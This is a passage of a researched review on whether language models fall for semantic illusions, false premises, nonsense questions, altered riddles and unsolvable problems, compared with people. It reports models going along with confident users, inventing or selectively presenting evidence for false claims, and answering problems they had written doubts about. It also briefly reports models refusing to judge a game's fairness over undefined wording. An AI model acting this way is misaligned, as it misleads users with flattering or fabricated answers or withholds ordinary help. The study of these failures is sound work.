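The instructions and scoring probably explain much of the gap. Cai and colleagues told the models that a one-word answer would usually be enough and that a question would "occasionally" have something wrong with it. They counted every reply other than "wrong" as a miss, so they would have failed a reply like "Peanuts, though Snoopy is a dog", which Hagendorff and colleagues would have marked correct.

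The word "occasionally" may have mattered too, because on the rational inference account, anyone who expects errors to be rare should let more of them pass. In fact, about half of the questions were distorted. ChatGPT also received many questions in the same chat, so a run of short, ordinary answers may have made it more likely to keep giving them.

Short answers alone don't seem to explain the difference. On the arithmetic puzzles, Hagendorff and colleagues told both versions of ChatGPT to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's score did not change significantly, and GPT-4's only fell from 95% to 88%. However, they did not try this with the illusions. Unlike the puzzles, which have correct short answers, the Moses question can only be answered briefly with "two" or an objection.

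The questions also differed in difficulty. Some of the new ones contained glaring errors, such as one asking what year Germany won World War II. Hannon and Daneman's set included a question about a board game with "cardinals" in place of bishops, an error that is easier to miss.

ChatGPT's almost perfect record on sound questions is another sign that it was reluctant to say "wrong". Its false alarm rate was 0.00, which means less than 0.005 before rounding. Combined with an average recall of 15%, this gives

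d′ = z(0.15) − z(0.005) = −1.04 − (−2.58) = 1.54

or more, compared with 0.98 for the people in Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment. On this measure, ChatGPT was at least as good as people at telling flawed questions from sound ones, and simply needed much stronger evidence before it would object. The exact number is unreliable, since the questions were different and one of the rates is so close to zero. But low recall on its own is clearly poor evidence that a model cannot tell the difference.

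Neither group ran the same model under both procedures, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

### Do these errors resemble a hurried person's?

A wrong answer to an illusion question nearly always looks human. If a model ignores the name "Moses" in "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", for any reason at all, the rest of the question still leads it to "two". *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that on other tasks that trip people up, most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Even GPT-3.5, the model with the most human-like errors, made them in only 21.7% of cases. The answer "two" is therefore weak evidence that a model errs the way people do. The comparison has to rest on whether the model knows the correct name, how close the wrong name is to it, and how attention to the name affects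 the error.

When asked separately about a fact it had overlooked, davinci-003 usually answered correctly. This is reasonably good evidence that it had the relevant knowledge, which makes its errors semantic illusions in the strict sense. There is no such evidence for the early ChatGPT or Vicuna. Vicuna in particular may have lacked some of the facts, and the scoring counted "don't know" as a miss.

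Only Cai and colleagues compared strong and weak impostors, and the small difference they found depends on two questions. They did not check for knowledge, so ignorance could also have produced the difference. On attention, davinci-003 improved a great deal when told to check for errors, far more than people did when Beucler and colleagues gave them unlimited time. But the test of davinci-003 included no questions without errors, so the improvement could partly reflect a greater tendency to object.

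Together, the two studies show that a language model can overlook an error it has the knowledge to detect. They don't establish that it does so for the same reasons or in the same pattern as a person.

### Had the models seen the questions before?

Psychologists have written about the Moses illusion since 1981, and the web text used to train a model probably includes many explanations of the trick. The model could therefore answer "It was Noah" from memory, so Hagendorff and colleagues commissioned new questions.

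Some of these questions are not very new, however. One asks when the astronaut Louis Armstrong walked on the moon, nearly the example that gave *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* its title. Two others have Noah receiving the Ten Commandments and parting the sea, which reverses the usual swap of Moses for Noah. Two more put the sinking of the Titanic in the Pacific, much like a question Hannon and Daneman had published about a liner sunk by an iceberg.

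Even so, familiarity with published examples can't easily explain ChatGPT's success. OpenAI built ChatGPT-3.5 on davinci-003, so the training data for both models presumably included largely the same web pages about the illusion, yet davinci-003 fell for most of the questions. If ChatGPT memorized the answers, it probably did so during its later training for conversation. The researchers consider such memorization less likely for the illusions than for their arithmetic puzzles, which all follow a few patterns.

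The other test also gives little sign that ChatGPT had memorised the trick questions. When Cai and colleagues removed the two published examples, the share of strong impostors that ChatGPT caught rose slightly, from 13% to 14%, so it had done worse on the published examples than on the rest.

A more general test for memorisation is to reword a question without changing the knowledge it requires. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this with 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions that is easy to find online. GPT-4o answered 58.8% of the originals correctly, 67.7% of the paraphrased versions and 59.4% of versions that referred to things indirectly. A model relying on remembered wording should have done worse on the new versions, so a question's presence online doesn't prove that a model has memorised it. The same method would work for semantic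 illusions.

### When a familiar puzzle changes

Memorisation can also cause a model to make mistakes. If a riddle appears hundreds of times in a model's training data, always with the same answer, the model may still give that answer after someone changes one crucial word.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss a well-known riddle. A father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given this answer even to versions where the mother had died in the crash, or where the wording stressed that the surgeon was a man. The philosophers compare this to the Moses illusion because in both cases the question seems to trigger a learned answer too quickly. They add that people may be less vulnerable to this riddle.

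Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They had 17 people collect simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and children's problems, and change each one as little as possible so that it needed a completely different solution. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. There were 158 pairs, and another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers.

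| | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Altered, with instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 21% | 32% |

Scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points on the altered puzzles. The models might have taken the changes for typos and solved the puzzle they thought the user meant. To test this, the researchers told them that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be read literally. The average gap only shrank to 47 points, so deliberately correcting supposed typos explains little of it. The instruction was not ideal, however, because guaranteeing that a problem is correct may also suggest that it has a solution, and 32 of the altered puzzles had none.

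The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance by refusing to say whether a game was fair because nobody had defined "fair".

Showing nine of the leading models five other altered puzzles with their solutions raised their scores by about 10 points on average. Showing them the original version of the same puzzle, with the instruction to read literally, raised scores by about 13 points. o1 did best with this help but still solved only 49% of the altered puzzles.

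A smaller test with 57 pairs of picture puzzles, many of which used famous optical illusions, hints at the cause. GPT-4.5 answered 91% of the original questions correctly but only 18% of the altered ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% and 34%. The researchers read the answers and found that the OpenAI models were much more likely to identify the illusion behind a picture. Recognising it helped with the original questions but apparently hurt with the altered ones.

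This resembles partial matching, in which a reader retrieves a stored fact and stops comparing too early. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe a similar tendency for models to stick to learned patterns when the context changes. They cite research that attributes this to training on next-word prediction, which rewards completing familiar patterns.

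The comparison with the Moses illusion is limited, partly because an altered puzzle often has a good answer, so the model's task is to solve it rather than object. Yan and colleagues also compared the models only with one another, not with people, who fall for brain teasers too. They chose originals that leading models could already solve, which makes the drop look larger. Selection is a bigger problem in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), where the instructions for altering famous puzzles included checking that large models still gave the old answer. Puzzles chosen this way can show that models make this error, but not how often.

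### What about the models of 2025 and 2026?

There seems to be no published test of current models on Moses-type questions that includes strong and weak impostors and a knowledge check. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that "early or smaller" models often answered "two", but they don't report testing newer ones. The closest evidence comes from the altered puzzles, but the newest models in Yan's test date from early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

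GPT-4 fell for only five of the 50 new questions in 2023, so a current model would probably catch nearly all of them. That would show it can spot a misplaced church or a wrong fairy-tale character, but not whether it would notice a subtler error in less familiar material. A better test would use facts that the model knows but that nobody has turned into a trick question, such as which of two similar minor characters in a little-known novel performs a particular action. The tester could swap the two names in some questions, use a less similar character in others and leave the rest unchanged.

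## Do current models challenge a false premise, and does longer reasoning help?

Few people ask chatbots how many animals Moses took on the Ark, but users often ask questions that assume something untrue. They might ask why the Egyptians built the Great Sphinx east of the Nile, when it stands to the west. This false premise resembles the wrong name in the Moses question, because the sentence reads smoothly and asks about something other than the error. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites research, including Erickson and Mattson's, suggesting that people process what a sentence takes for granted faster and less deeply.

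When a model accepts a false premise, however, the reason is harder to identify. Most people know that Noah took the animals on the ark, but a model may not have learned which side of the Nile the Sphinx is on. Or it may have learned the fact but leave the error uncorrected because a correction could seem impolite, or because the user wants something that depends on the premise, such as an essay defending it. A listener can answer the Moses question sensibly by silently replacing Moses with Noah, but no such substitution works for a question about a medical procedure that doesn't exist.

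### A hundred nonsense questions

*BullshitBench v2*, by Peter Gostev, tests this last case with 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. One legal question concerned the "fiduciary intensity" of the sections of a board resolution. Directors have fiduciary duties, but lawyers don't rate sections of a document by fiduciary intensity. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it.

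Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge whether each answer clearly pushes back, only partly challenges the premise, or accepts the nonsense. Arena, a company that ranks language models, reports that the judges agree about 80% of the time. Across the 88 configurations in its results, many of them the same model with different reasoning settings, the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%.

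| Developer | Highest reported score | Some other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79%; Claude Opus 4.1: 43% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5: 78% | |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, several agents: 67% | Grok 4.20, one agent: 56% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 48% | o3: 26%; GPT-4o: 12%; GPT-4o-mini: 2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 20% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 13% | |

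Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 13% with 685 billion parameters, while Qwen 3.5 scored 78% with 397 billion. Newer models didn't always do better either. Google's score fell between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, though Anthropic's more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

In May 2026 Gostev added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 of the questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. GPT-5.4's best result included more clear rejections, but Gostev ran the chat version of GPT-5.5 only at its default setting. All these scores predate the strongest models of late 2026, and the uneven trend makes it hard to predict how those models would score.

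### Does Claude really notice more?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both a judge and the top scorer, so favoritism is a concern. Ashita Orbis, a pseudonymous critic, checked for it in *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, using 8,000 published answers with scores from 0 (accepted the nonsense) to 2 (clear pushback). The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models 0.045 points lower than the other two judges did, while the GPT-5.2 judge scored OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the other judges did. Favoritism by the Claude judge therefore doesn't explain Claude's lead.

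Ashita Orbis raises a different objection, that the benchmark's charts use the word "detection" when the scores measure pushback. All three judges gave Gemini's answer about fiduciary intensity a zero, even though Gemini had noticed that the term was odd. A keyword search found an explicit sign of detection, such as "nonsensical" or "not a real concept", in about 6% of the answers with the lowest mark. Counting these as partial challenges would barely change the ranking, raising Anthropic's average from 1.35 to 1.36 and OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78. A keyword search can miss subtler doubts, but most of the low marks seem fair, and a user who receives a scoring system for fiduciary intensity is misled whether or not the model noticed the problem.

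A more basic problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so the benchmark has no false alarm rate.

Claude's lead also disappears in a test with more ordinary requests. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, sports products and books. In one, the user wants a book with print larger than 12 points, but the information given to the model doesn't include font sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60.0% of the flawed requests, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%. When these models flagged a request, they usually identified the flaw correctly, so their main failure was not noticing the flaw or not mentioning it.

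GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the requests, which may have affected their scores. The models did worst on requests that lacked necessary details, but a provisional suggestion may be a reasonable reply to those. Even so, Claude's 91% on nonsense questions is a poor guide to how often it will object to a flawed request that looks normal.

### When the user sounds sure

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how much it matters that the user seems to believe the premise. They collected about 13,000 true, false and mixed claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five queries. For the false claim about the Sphinx, these were:

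1. a neutral request to verify it
2. a remark that the user has heard it, with a request to hear more
3. a statement that it is widely accepted, with a request for further evidence
4. a request for help with an article confirming it
5. a demand for a report confirming it

They tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026. One of these, GPT-OSS 20B, also judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, and its verdicts closely matched those of three people on a sample of about 400 answers. The table shows how often the models rejected false claims, first in response to the neutral query and then to the demand for a report. For GPT-5 Mini, the first column gives results with minimal reasoning.

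| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73% → 16% | 79% → 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75% → 37% | 80% → 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73% → 47% | 79% → 53% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% → 54% | 79% → 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% → 57% | 85% → 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% → 45% | 84% → 59% |

The neutral query tests whether the model can identify the false claims. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 84% of them when asked neutrally but only 59% when the user demanded a report. Unless some of its neutral rejections were lucky guesses, it therefore went along with at least a quarter of the false claims despite being able to recognise them as false.

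The second query, in which the user only mentions having heard the claim, resembles the Moses question more closely than the demand for a report does, because a model that writes the report may just be following instructions. Compared with the neutral query, the second query lowered the rejection rate of models using reasoning by 5 to 10 percentage points, a much smaller drop than when users demanded a report.

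More insistent wording also made models agree more often with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these rose from 80% to 91%, so part of the effect is that models agree more with a confident user, whether the claim is true or false.

Sieker and colleagues looked more closely at the wording. They wrote 1,104 German prompts that each falsely placed a politician at another party's conference. In one, they asked whether the right-wing AfD resented that its own Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the center-right CDU. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. All three models are old and two are very small, so the pattern of errors matters more than the rates.

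The type of word that introduced the premise, such as "resent", "after" or "stopped", had no consistent effect on whether the models objected. Adding a word like "possibly" to a plain question lowered Llama's objection rate from 21% to 9% but barely changed GPT-4o's.

Plausibility mattered much more. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the premises in which the politician did something unusual for a party conference, such as karaoke, but only 74% of those with a typical activity, such as a speech. It rejected 91% when the two parties were at opposite ends of the political spectrum and 70% when they were the neighboring Left and Social Democrats. This resembles the effect of a strong impostor, since the model accepted false details more often when they fitted the context. But Sieker and colleagues did not separately check what GPT-4o knew, and it could reasonably be less certain that a politician never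 gave a speech at a friendly party's conference than that they never sang karaoke at a hostile one.

### What longer reasoning changes

Arena reports that reasoning often lowered BullshitBench scores in most model families outside Anthropic. On the same benchmark, Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings for the same models and found that more reasoning helped in eight cases, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in six.

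The scoring may partly explain this, because it penalises answers in which the help outweighs the objection. Average scores fell by 0.114 points for models whose answers got longer with reasoning, and rose by 0.040 for models whose answers got shorter. But accepting a nonsense question could also be what makes an answer longer, since a model that accepts the question has more to write than one that rejects it. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning began by denying that the effect in the question existed. With reasoning, it called the same prompt "a magnificent question" and answered it. The second answer looks more like acceptance of the premise than the deeper understanding that Ashita Orbis sees in it.

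Reasoning helped a little with the claims that Sathyanathan and colleagues collected, raising overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. Models using it still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five kinds of query. Some of the improvement came only from disagreeing more often. With reasoning, for example, Qwen 3 8B rejected 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, improved mainly on true claims.

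Reasoning also led the models to give fewer neutral answers, which helps when a claim is simply true or false but hurts when it is partly both. On these mixed claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 18.5% to 5.0%, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 26% to 8%. A wrong answer is also more likely to mislead the user when it is confident.

To see how the errors arose, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. The model had expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases, and in most of these it then made a small factual error while gathering evidence and built on that error in later steps. It presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it in 43% of cases, and in about 12% it invented evidence, nearly always because the user had asked for an article or a report. The models used their reasoning to argue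 for the premise instead of checking it.

Chen and colleagues found that the quality of models' objections peaked at an intermediate amount of reasoning and declined when the reasoning became very long. Harder requests could partly explain the decline, because models may write more when a request confuses them.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Reasoning models have particular trouble with questions that leave out essential information. For *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" They also paired 300 simple word problems with questions from other problems, so that a story about Paco's cookies ends with "How many pencils does she have?", and removed a necessary condition from 582 school math problems and 58 competition problems. A good response would point out that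 the problem can't be solved as it stands.

The table shows some results for the school problems, with length in tokens. The last column gives the share of incomplete problems for which the model pointed out the gap and declined to answer or asked for more information. The first two models are not reasoning models.

| | Length, complete problem | Length, incomplete problem | Pointed out the gap |
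|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 519 | 2,302 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 24% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 56% |

The reasoning models typically wrote two to four times as much when a problem was incomplete, yet most of them were less likely than ordinary models to point out that information was missing. The exception was o1, which did better than any of the ordinary models, so a model can reason at length without making up an answer.

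The two Qwen models make the fairest comparison because they have the same base. The reasoning version caught far fewer gaps, but it wrongly objected to only 0.2% of the complete problems, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary version. Their d′ values are about 2.2 and 2.4, respectively, but these depend on roughly one and three false alarms, so the difference means little. The two models may have been about equally good at telling incomplete problems from complete ones, with the reasoning version more reluctant to object.

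The models' written reasoning supports this. In 95.5% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the school problem was solvable, on average by about the second step, yet it declined to answer only 17% of the time. With the formulas, it always expressed doubt but declined only 6% of the time. R1 used words like "perhaps" and "maybe" about 45 times per incomplete problem and only four times per complete one, so this wasn't just a habit of hedging. The models kept rereading the question and guessing what the user had meant, but usually answered in the end.

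*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable but fail to express this. Because the models detected the problem, these failures are not semantic illusions in the usual sense, but the user still gets an unsupported answer.

### Is training to blame?

Arena suggests that training teaches reasoning models to try to solve whatever problem they receive. Developers commonly reward these models for reaching the correct final answer. If every training problem has a solution, a model never earns a reward by saying that a problem can't be solved.

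In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard reinforcement finetuning cut models' refusal rate on unanswerable math problems by more than 80% in some cases. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also carried over to factual questions.

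In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline across 20 datasets, some of which contained false premises. Reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer when they should. Fan and colleagues also found that a small model can pick up this tendency from just 50 examples. After they trained it on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the unsolvable formulas, it wrote more and pointed out fewer gaps in the school problems.

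Arena also proposes that noticing nonsense is a separate skill that developers can train, citing the rise in Claude's scores. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiment by Shi and colleagues supports both. Training on solvable problems reduced refusals, and a small change to the training data largely restored them. The rise in Claude's scores is weaker evidence, because Anthropic presumably changed many things between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

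Training on Claude's answers doesn't seem to be enough to make a model challenge false premises. According to Anthropic, the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax collected large numbers of exchanges with Claude for training, yet these models scored no better on BullshitBench than models without such data. The exchanges may have contained few flawed questions.

But reasoning training doesn't always make models less critical. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on chains of deductions, some starting from contradictory premises. Ordinary models almost never noticed the contradiction and usually derived an answer anyway. Reasoning models noticed it more often, but still unreliably.

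The type of flaw may explain the difference. A model may notice a contradiction in a chain of rules only by working through the steps, whereas an undefined variable is visible immediately. If so, written reasoning would help a model find a hidden flaw, but its training would largely determine whether it then objects or keeps looking for an answer. This is only a guess, since these studies used different models and tasks.

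### Extra reasoning compared with extra time

Extra time helped Beucler and colleagues' participants a little and rarely made them worse. Reasoning also helped models a little on false claims, but it made many of them worse on nonsense questions.

People and reasoning models both seem to have doubts that they don't act on. People's doubts showed only as slightly lower confidence, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote its doubts out at length.

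However, Beucler and colleagues always gave people the option of rejecting the question, whereas the models in most of these tests had to object without being offered that option. An explicit instruction to check for invalid assumptions helped davinci-003 a great deal in 2023, so some of the current models' failures might also disappear if the prompt said that rejecting the question was acceptable.

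## Are models deceived by sentences that only seem to make sense?

A person who answers "two" to the Moses question may not know who built the Ark. Other sentences contain errors that any speaker of the language can find, yet most people accept them on first reading. Finding these errors requires no outside facts, so ignorance is less likely to explain why someone misses them, although a model may still have a poor grasp of grammar. Researchers have tested people and models on three such sentences.

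### Three sentences that sound fine

The first is the comparative illusion, as in "More people have been to Russia than I have." The words "more people" begin a comparison between two numbers of people, but "than I have" doesn't give a second number. Restoring the missing words makes the problem obvious: "More people have been to Russia than I have been to Russia." Zhang, Wang and Shain had 494 people rate how natural such sentences sounded. Participants rated versions ending in "than I have" about as natural as sensible sentences like "Many students have been to Russia more than I have". The illusion was weaker with "than the teachers have" and weaker still with "than the teacher has".

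The second is the depth-charge illusion, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Most people think this means that every head injury deserves attention, but it literally means that every head injury should be ignored, even the most trivial. The psychologists Wason and Reich, who described the illusion in 1979, compared it with "No missile is too small to be banned", which has the same grammar and means that even the smallest missile should be banned. The head injury sentence also wrongly implies that the more trivial an injury is, the less reason there is to ignore it.

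The third illusion involves a misplaced "ever", as in "The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment." "Ever" usually needs a negative word that applies to its own clause, as in "No student has ever been to Antarctica". Here "no" applies only to the critics, so the main clause is "The authors have ever received acknowledgment". This is a grammatical error, not strictly a semantic anomaly. This illusion also depends the most on hurry. As Zhang and Gibson (2026) recount in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, people accept the sentence more readily than one without "no" when they must judge quickly, but not when they have unlimited time.

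### Do people repair what they read?

Zhang, Wang and Shain think people accept the comparative because they infer what the speaker probably meant. To identify possible intended meanings, the researchers asked 199 other people to make each sentence sensible with as few edits as possible. About 80% of the edits produced a plausible sentence. At least half changed the role of "more" so that the sentence compared how often people did something, as in "Students have been to Russia more than I have".

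The researchers then used these edits to estimate the probability of each intended meaning. They took the prior probability of each corrected sentence from GPT-2, a small language model, and assumed that each extra word edited made a slip about 2.7 times less likely. The first group had rated a sentence as more natural when its corrections were more probable on average. This held after the researchers accounted for the probability of the original sentence, its position in the list and the rating of its sensible counterpart. The average over several corrections also predicted the ratings better than the single most probable correction, so readers may have several possible meanings in mind at once.

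This is the best evidence so far that rational inference explains the comparative illusion, because it predicts small differences in the illusion's strength. But the researchers first reminded the editors that "more" can compare either numbers or frequencies, which may have suggested the most popular edit. People who can repair a sentence on request might not do so in ordinary reading. Zhang, Wang and Shain also consider their theory compatible with good-enough processing, since it describes which meaning readers reach, but not how they reach it.

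Zhang and Gibson offer a related explanation for "ever". They propose that readers remember small words imprecisely and sometimes swap "the" and "no", which would give the acceptable sentence "No authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment". If so, the illusion should be stronger when the two words are more alike. They tested other pairs in six experiments without a time limit, each with about 50 people. "Many authors that few critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment" produced an illusion, as did a version with "most" and "few", but the original pair did not.

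Two words counted as similar to the extent that they appear in the same contexts in large collections of text. On this measure, "few" and "many" scored 0.83, compared with 0.52 for "no" and "the". Across the seven pairs, the illusion tended to be stronger when the words were more similar. The effect was modest, since people rated most of the sentences between neutral and somewhat unnatural, and there were only seven pairs. Still, extra time apparently doesn't keep readers from being fooled when the words are easy enough to confuse.

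### Using surprisal in place of a judgment

Older language models can't reliably answer questions about whether a sentence is acceptable, so researchers look at the probabilities the models assign to its words. The surprisal of word number *i* in a sentence is

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where the words after the bar are those that come before it. Averaging over all N words gives a score for the whole sentence, usually expressed as perplexity:

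perplexity = 2^((1/N) × the sum of the surprisals)

If four words have surprisals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, for example, the average is 5 and the perplexity is 2⁵ = 32. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, whatever the reason. In a story about breakfast, "durian" would have high surprisal without being an error, while "two" has low surprisal as an answer to the Moses question but is wrong. No surprisal value marks when a model has detected an anomaly, so researchers can only compare sentences that differ as little as possible and check whether surprisal in the illusory sentence is closer to that in a sound sentence or a bad one.

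### Four early models

*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) made this comparison with four models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict the next word, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The study used 32 sets of sentences per illusion. Each set had an illusory sentence, a sound one and a plainly bad one, such as "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored". A model prone to the illusion should give the illusory sentence a lower score than the bad one. With four models and two measures, each illusion had eight tests.

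| | Sound sentence scored better than bad one | Illusory sentence scored better than bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Depth-charge | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Misplaced "ever" | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The models usually distinguished acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, but no model showed all three illusions on either measure. The researchers tentatively concluded that errors in structure fool models more easily than errors in meaning. Even the result for "ever" is uncertain, because all four successes came from surprisal rather than perplexity, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

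The "ever" illusion may also have a different cause in models. All four gave "ever" a higher probability after a misplaced "never", an error that does not fool people. Zhang and Gibson's theory can't easily explain this, because a reader is unlikely to swap "never" with "the". Perhaps a negative word made "ever" more probable wherever that word stood.

A model can avoid the depth-charge illusion either by understanding the sentence or by failing to follow it. The second seems more likely here, because the models gave worse scores to clumsy but sensible sentences, such as "No head injury is too trivial to not be ignored", than to similar sentences that made no sense.

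The version of GPT-3 tested here, davinci-003, had fallen for most of Hagendorff and colleagues' trick questions, but it showed an illusion in only two of its six tests. Either being prone to one kind of illusion is a weak predictor of being prone to the other, or word probabilities measure something different from answers.

### Does GPT-4o-mini read in a good-enough way?

In *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, Cong and Rayz (2025) asked the chat model GPT-4o-mini to rate 120 sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (fully acceptable). Half were comparatives of three kinds, and the rest were other good and bad sentences. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment and are approximate, because Cong and Rayz read them off graphs.

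| | Example | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did | 5.55 | 6.5 |
| Strong illusion | … than the Americans did | 5.50 | 5.5 |
| Weak illusion | … than the American did | 5.10 | 4.5 |

The model's ratings fall in the same order as people's, which Cong and Rayz take as a sign of human-like processing. But the model's ratings span less than half a point, while people's span about two points. Assuming 20 sentences of each kind, the gap of 0.05 between sound sentences and strong illusions is about a quarter of its standard error, so the model may not have distinguished them. The gap between strong and weak illusions is about twice its standard error and more likely to be real.

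The model gave the plainly bad sentences an average of 3.05, so it could use the lower part of the scale, but it didn't mark the illusions down much. This fits its very low score on BullshitBench.

Cong and Rayz also asked GPT-4o-mini and 24 people a follow-up question, such as "Who made fewer sandwiches?" The model and the people usually chose the phrase just before "did". After strong illusions, 91% of people's answers and 89% of the model's were like "the Americans". After weak illusions, 93% of people's answers and 75% of the model's were like "the American". Cong and Rayz argue that a rational reader would have repaired the sentence and answered "Americans" in both cases, so they take these answers as evidence of shallow, good-enough reading.

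That argument is weak, because people's most common repair of the sentence leads to the same answers. Someone who takes the sentence to mean "Brazilians made sandwiches more than the American did" should also answer "the American". The question therefore can't show whether a reader repaired the sentence or copied the nearest phrase.

The surprisal results, which come from seven other models, are mixed. Surprisal averaged over the whole sentence did not distinguish the three kinds of comparative. At the word "did", surprisal was highest for weak illusions, as expected, but lower for strong illusions than for sound sentences. Cong and Rayz suggest that the strong illusions fooled these models even more than they fool people. A simpler explanation is that "did" is easier to predict after "than the Americans" than after "than Americans".

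A third test replaced some of the nouns with invented words such as "vun". GPT-4o-mini's ratings fell by about a point but stayed in the same order, so it was responding to the words as well as the structure. All the ratings and answers come from this one small chat model. They show that it accepts these comparatives about as readily as sound ones, but not that it uses the same shortcuts as people.

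### Apples and pears

A whole story can also seem to make sense when it doesn't. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues tested ten language models on short Dutch texts that psychologists had written for people. In one, a woman called Megan finds a bowl of fruit at her hotel. She eats a yellow pear but not a green apple. The next morning, she "again" eats an apple. The ending is incoherent because she hasn't eaten an apple before, but the apple she left in the bowl can make it seem right.

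Each of the 36 stories had four versions. The table gives the average surprisal of the Dutch words for "ate an apple" in GEITje, a Dutch model with seven billion parameters.

| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | "Again ate an apple" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | coherent | 5.1 |
| an apple | a pear | coherent | 6.2 |
| a pear | an apple | incoherent (the illusion) | 10.7 |
| a pear | a pear | incoherent | 19.4 |

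The uneaten apple lowered the surprisal of the incoherent ending by almost nine bits, making that ending more than 400 times as probable. All ten models ranked the four versions in this order. A second set of stories, in which a manager and an assistant each eat a piece of fruit, gave similar results.

Part of the drop may occur because the last version doesn't mention an apple before the ending, rather than because "apple" is the wrong word there. Language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the text, even when it is irrelevant, an effect known as contextual entrainment. Separating the two effects would require a version that mentions an apple for some unrelated reason.

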